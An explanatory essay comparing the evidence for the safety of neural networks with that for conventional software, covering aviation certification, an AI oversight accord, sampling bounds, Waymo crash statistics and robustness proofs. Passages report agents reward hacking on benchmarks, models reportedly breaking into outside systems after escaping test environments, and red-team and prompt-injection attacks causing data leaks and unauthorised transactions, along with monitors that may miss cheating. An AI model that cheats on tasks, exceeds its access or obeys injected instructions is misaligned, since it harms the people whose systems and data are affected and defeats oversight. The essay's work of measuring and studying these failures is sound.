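Average accuracy can hide new errors introduced by retraining. Pei and colleagues retrained networks on inputs DeepXplore had generated and improved accuracy by up to 3%, but this is a net gain. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures correctly before retraining and 9,300 afterwards. Retraining may have fixed 300 errors and introduced none, or fixed 800 and introduced 500. Developers have to compare the two networks' answers picture by picture to find out, and the comparison doesn't cover pictures outside the test set.

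Repairs to ordinary code can also cause harm elsewhere, as the 19-year-old memory leak in Linux showed. But a reviewer can see which lines a repair changed and work out which inputs reach them.

### Networks in aircraft

To certify airliner software, developers must trace each requirement to the code that meets it. Bezzecchi and colleagues at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace explain that this is difficult for a neural network because people can't interpret its weights. European guidance instead asks developers to record where the training data came from, how they prepared it and which training run produced the network.

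Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, adds a stage before DO-178C applies for preparing data, training the network and checking the result.

The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first version will cover only levels C and D. The committee has not agreed on guidance for the more critical levels, A and B.

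The European regulator EASA will also exclude levels A and B at first, and will accept only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Its wider rules are still proposals. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) says a new draft of its technical guidance, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

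The American regulator, the FAA, has started with individual products. It has approved a way for Collins to show that a small network meets the existing rules. The network belongs to level D and suggests cruising altitudes, which pilots can ignore. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Engineers could use that algorithm as an oracle, which they rarely have for a network.

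Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that ED-324 focuses more on the development process than on the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Rushby had a similar objection to DO-178C, because he could not connect its objectives to a failure rate.

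### Auditors for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no certification standard comparable to DO-178C. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

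The controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The controls cover risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into computer systems. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments.

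In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters reported these dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

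Under the accord, auditors assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, which is a much narrower task than judging whether a model's answers are right. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies will develop the standards themselves, much as vendors write their own security targets under the Common Criteria, but the Common Criteria scheme has accredited laboratories and published levels of assurance. An auditor hired by the December deadline may have to start a month before the minimum standards exist.

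Testing a narrow task doesn't require specifying what makes an answer helpful. For example, a company can require its monitoring system to raise an alarm whenever a model enters a computer without permission. An auditor can test this by staging such intrusions and counting the alarms, although the result will cover only the kinds of intrusion the auditor thought to stage.

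## How does the evidence for neural networks compare in strength and cost?

Most evidence about general-purpose models comes from sampling. Testers give a model many prompts or tasks and count the failures. They don't need a full specification as long as somebody can recognise a bad answer, and engineers can compare the resulting failure rate with the rates they expect of software.

### Ten thousand clean answers

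Suppose a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a failure. The zero-failure bound applies to prompts as well as to hours, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail on 300,000 of a billion prompts.

The same result would be good enough for a nuclear protection system. Regulators want evidence that such a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 10,000 trials without a failure show this with more than 99% confidence. But a protection system may act only 60 times in its life, while a popular model is used so often that even a very low failure rate produces many failures.

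Testers can buy more prompts, but somebody also has to judge the answers. This table assumes that a prompt costs one cent and that a person paid $75 an hour takes a minute to judge each answer:

| Failure rate to show with 95% confidence | Clean prompts needed | Cost of the prompts | Cost of human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $3,750 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $3.75 million |
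| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $3.75 billion |

Another model can judge the answers for much less money. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a language model that reads the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and flags cheating. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified. It still treats its figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor misses one failure in five at random, 10,000 apparently clean answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.75 in 10,000. Running more prompts won't reveal a kind of failure that the monitor can't detect.

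The bound also assumes that the test prompts resemble those in real use. People may start using a model for tasks that nobody tested, and an attacker will look for prompts that make it fail.

### How often agents cheat

Some failures are common enough to measure directly. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

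The lowest cheating rate is GPT-6.2 Astra's, at 1 in 125. Gray Swan wants a rate very close to zero because agents "meet chances like these many times a day" (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Given 50 such chances a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat at least once on about a third of days, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat about 31 times a day.

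These rates are much higher than the one failure in 1,000 demands that nuclear regulators accept, but most cheating does far less harm than a failed reactor shutdown. Rates from 25 scenarios may not apply to other situations, however many times testers run each scenario. If a model never cheated in 25 independently chosen kinds of situation, testers could be 95% confident only that it cheats in no more than 11% of all kinds.

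### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best statistical evidence for any system that depends on neural networks, because crashes are fairly easy to recognise and their rates can be compared with those of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe, using human rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

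| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before release by test-driving alone.

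Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of an expected 58).

This is possible partly because injuries are much more common than deaths, and partly because an 82% improvement is far easier to detect than the 20% improvement in the RAND example. Most of the miles came from commercial service, so the public was exposed to the risk while the company collected the evidence.

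There is still too little evidence to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. At the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about 3 deaths over that distance, so an average driver would have had about a 5% chance of being involved in none. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, gives an estimate from outside Waymo. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. That left 64 crashes, 68% fewer than for human drivers over the same distance. There were 81% fewer crashes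 with injuries. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and could not calculate rates for its competitors because those companies don't publish their mileage.

At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. Based on three serious crashes in that time, we can say with 95% confidence that such crashes happen less than once in 1.4 million hours. If every such crash counted as a dangerous failure, this rate would meet the limit for SIL 2, the second-lowest safety integrity level for industrial control systems. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is about 700 times lower than once in 1.4 million hours. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's figures include crashes that other drivers caused, and the aviation limit applies to each kind of failure separately.

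Waymo's record also combines the miles driven by successive versions of its software and hardware, and the company relies on a separate safety case before it releases a new version. Applying the zero-failure bound strictly would mean restarting the count after each change. The cars can also get advice from people at a remote centre, so the miles don't show how the networks would perform alone.

### Attacks on AI models

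Red teams deliberately try to make AI models break their rules, whereas drivers rarely try to make a driverless car fail. In 2025 Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, they made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, causing violations such as data leaks and unauthorised financial transactions. Every model failed at least once in every category of attack.

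These totals give a success rate of 3.4%, or one in every 29 attempts. The news report also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must be counted differently. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

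The report doesn't include how long the contestants worked. If each attempt took a minute, the 1.8 million attempts would have taken 30,000 hours. At $60 an hour, the wage of an American penetration tester, that time would cost $1.8 million. Each success would then cost about $29, compared with $87 for each valid finding by the professionals who attacked a university's network. But many of the 62,000 successes may have exploited the same few weaknesses, whereas each professional's findings were distinct vulnerabilities.

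Newer models differ greatly in how well they resist attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, which allowed up to 15 attacks, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But an attacker can repeat the process, and if the results of separate rounds were independent, 30 rounds of 15 attacks would give about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Argon.

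Developers can train a model to refuse the attacks in a red team's report, but they then have to check whether it resists variations on those attacks and whether the retraining changed its other answers.

### A proof about two neurons

A proof can cover inputs that no tester has tried. A task such as recognising cats has no full specification, so researchers prove narrower properties of networks. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), the most studied of these is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer.

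To define robustness exactly, let c be an input such as a photograph, f the network and ε (epsilon) the largest change allowed. The network is robust at c if, for every input x,

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies class f(x) = class f(c)

Here ‖x − c‖ measures how much the two inputs differ, for example as the largest change to any pixel, and the class is the network's highest-scoring answer.

A very small network shows how such a proof works. It looks at the brightness x of one pixel and has two neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

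a = max(0, 2x)

b = max(0, x − 5)

score = a − b − 10

The network answers "sign" if the score is positive and "no sign" otherwise. At a brightness of 10, a is 20, b is 5 and the score is 5, so the answer is "sign". To prove that the answer stays the same for every brightness from 9 to 11, a tool can use interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron's value. In this case, a lies between 18 and 22, and b between 4 and 6. Using the smallest a and the largest b, the score is at least 18 − 6 − 10 = 2, so the answer is "sign" for every brightness in the range.

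| Range of brightness | Range of a | Range of b | Calculated bounds on the score | True range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 18 to 22 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
| 8 to 12 | 16 to 24 | 3 to 7 | −1 to 11 | 3 to 7 |
| 8 to 10 | 16 to 20 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| 10 to 12 | 20 to 24 | 5 to 7 | 3 to 9 | 5 to 7 |

The calculation fails for the wider range of 8 to 12, even though the answer is still always "sign". The lower bound is −1 because the tool combines the value of a at brightness 8 with the value of b at brightness 12, and the pixel can't have both brightnesses at once. The usual remedy, shown in the last two rows, is to split the range in half and prove each half separately.

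Large networks can need a great many splits. Many networks have neurons that are either off (with an output of zero) or on, and 100 such neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations of states. Tools avoid most of these by calculating tighter bounds and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. For common kinds of network and property, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. This difficulty concerns the hardest cases, and tools often solve others quickly.

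In one respect, these networks are easier to verify than ordinary programs. A typical network runs a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and a tool with enough time can always settle a question about it.

### The largest networks

Researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers set 3,618 questions about 553 networks, and for each one a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined form of the bounds above with splitting.

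The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million weights and other parameters. Researchers entered it with 18 questions and an average time limit of 20 minutes each, but its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool answered them. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), the best tools can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons, but going beyond a few million remains difficult. The competition's networks for classifying sentences have only about 4,000 parameters, while a large language model has billions.

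Machine time for these proofs is cheap. The time limits for all 3,618 questions add up to 147.5 hours, or about two and a half minutes per question. If a suitable computer costs $2.50 an hour, a question costs about 10 cents, and 10,000 questions cost about $1,000.

But each robustness proof covers only small changes to one input. One of the competition's image classifiers takes pictures made up of 3,072 numbers. If each number has 256 possible values, there are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures. A proof that lets each number change by one step up or down covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ of them, so covering them all would take more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ proofs. Most of those pictures are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the meaningful ones. A robustness proof also doesn't show that the network's original answer was right. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof may only show that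 it makes the same mistake on similar pictures.

Proofs can establish more about networks with few inputs. One example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, whose networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. Albarghouthi gives the example of requiring such a network to choose a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. A proof of this property can cover a whole range of positions and speeds, so it is much closer to the requirements engineers write for ordinary flight software.

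### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Most of these tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each calculation. Manino and colleagues give the example of a function used in some neurons, x / (|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic always rises as x rises. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Such errors can build up over many steps, and they depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. The researchers report that the errors are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs for networks.

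Some verification tools for ordinary C programs take rounding into account. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small examples of neural-network code for which they already knew the right verdict. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the examples, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. When they gave a verdict, it was wrong about a fifth of the time. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Most had improved a great deal between 2023 and 2024, though, after the researchers published an earlier set of examples.

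Rounding also made VNN-COMP hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the rules of a question, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the rules exactly. They still gave full points if the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, but did not treat such a counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof.

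A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one, so guessing raises its score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand. They can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after a search that its developer says is not a proof. Some other entrants use methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

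The tool in second place, vibecheck, was written largely by an AI, Claude Code, which its developers at Stony Brook University used for two months. Its high rank suggests that AI can make verification tools much cheaper to build, as it has done for proofs about ordinary software.

### The figures side by side

| Practice | Conventional software | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Six hours a week per developer at Microsoft; 65% of reviewers in one experiment found an SQL injection and 21% a negative number of days | Researchers can examine some mechanisms, but not the whole of a large model |
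| Functional testing | About 248 million tests before each SQLite release | 10,000 clean prompts leave a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000 |
| Performance testing | $400 in machine time for two hours on 500 servers | The same methods apply |
| Record in service | 100 million hours on the A320 family without a catastrophic software failure | About 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271.3 million driverless miles |
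| Red-teaming | Ten testers, paid $2,000 each, found 49 vulnerabilities in a university's network | Nearly 2,000 people broke the rules of all 22 models, with over 62,000 successes |
| Certification | $300,000 to $750,000 for an EAL4 security evaluation in the mid-2000s | No comparable standard for general-purpose models; aviation's first standard for networks was still a draft in October 2026 |
| Proof | $362 a line for seL4, for every input | About 10 cents of machine time per question, usually for small changes to one input |

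The evidence for neural networks is often cheap, so a larger budget would not by itself make it as strong as the evidence for conventional software. A company could pay for a million robustness proofs as easily as for a million prompts and still not know how its model would behave on an unfamiliar task.

### Three positions

People who accept all these figures can still disagree about what standard of evidence neural networks should meet. One position is that engineers never proved most conventional software correct either, so networks need only match its record. Waymo makes a similar argument to people who would wait until driverless cars are perfect. It cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

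This argument is strong where somebody has measured both the network and the people or programs it replaces. For example, the police record human crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage. Most uses of general-purpose models have neither kind of measurement. Waymo's record also isn't evidence for competitors that keep their mileage private. A good record takes time to build, and it is weaker evidence if the developer keeps replacing the network.

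A second position is that the same test results are weaker evidence of correctness for a network than for ordinary software. Salay and Czarnecki's count of the car-safety methods that can't be used on networks supports this. If a conventional program passes 10,000 tests, engineers can also check its modules separately, work out from the code why the untested cases should resemble the tested ones, and often fix a bug by changing only a small part of the code.

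The statistics don't directly support the second position. If the test inputs match real use, 10,000 clean results give the same bound for a network as for a hand-written program, because the formula doesn't depend on how the program works inside. The second position therefore relies on the other evidence, whose value is hard to measure, as Rushby found with aviation's objectives. This evidence matters most when the inputs or the program change, because the old test results then no longer apply.

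The third position is that testing is not enough where failure could be disastrous. Manino and colleagues write that developers must prove a network's software correct before using it in a safety-critical system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues apply a similar idea to powerful AI in general. They propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI will meet the specification if the model is accurate.

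Albarghouthi favours verification but accepts that nobody can fully specify tasks such as recognition and translation. A specification of acceptable outcomes may be easier to write, because it only has to define what the system must never do, not what a good translation is. The model of the world is harder to write. The seL4 proof needed assumptions about a single processor, and some of them were wrong. A proof about an AI that deals with people would need assumptions about how they behave.

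Engineers can avoid part of this problem by proving something about a simple program that limits what the network can do. For example, a robot's network might choose each movement while a short conventional program cuts the power whenever the arm exceeds a set speed. The proof covers the short program and doesn't depend on how the network works. This is much harder for a model that gives advice, because no simple program can determine whether the advice is dangerous.
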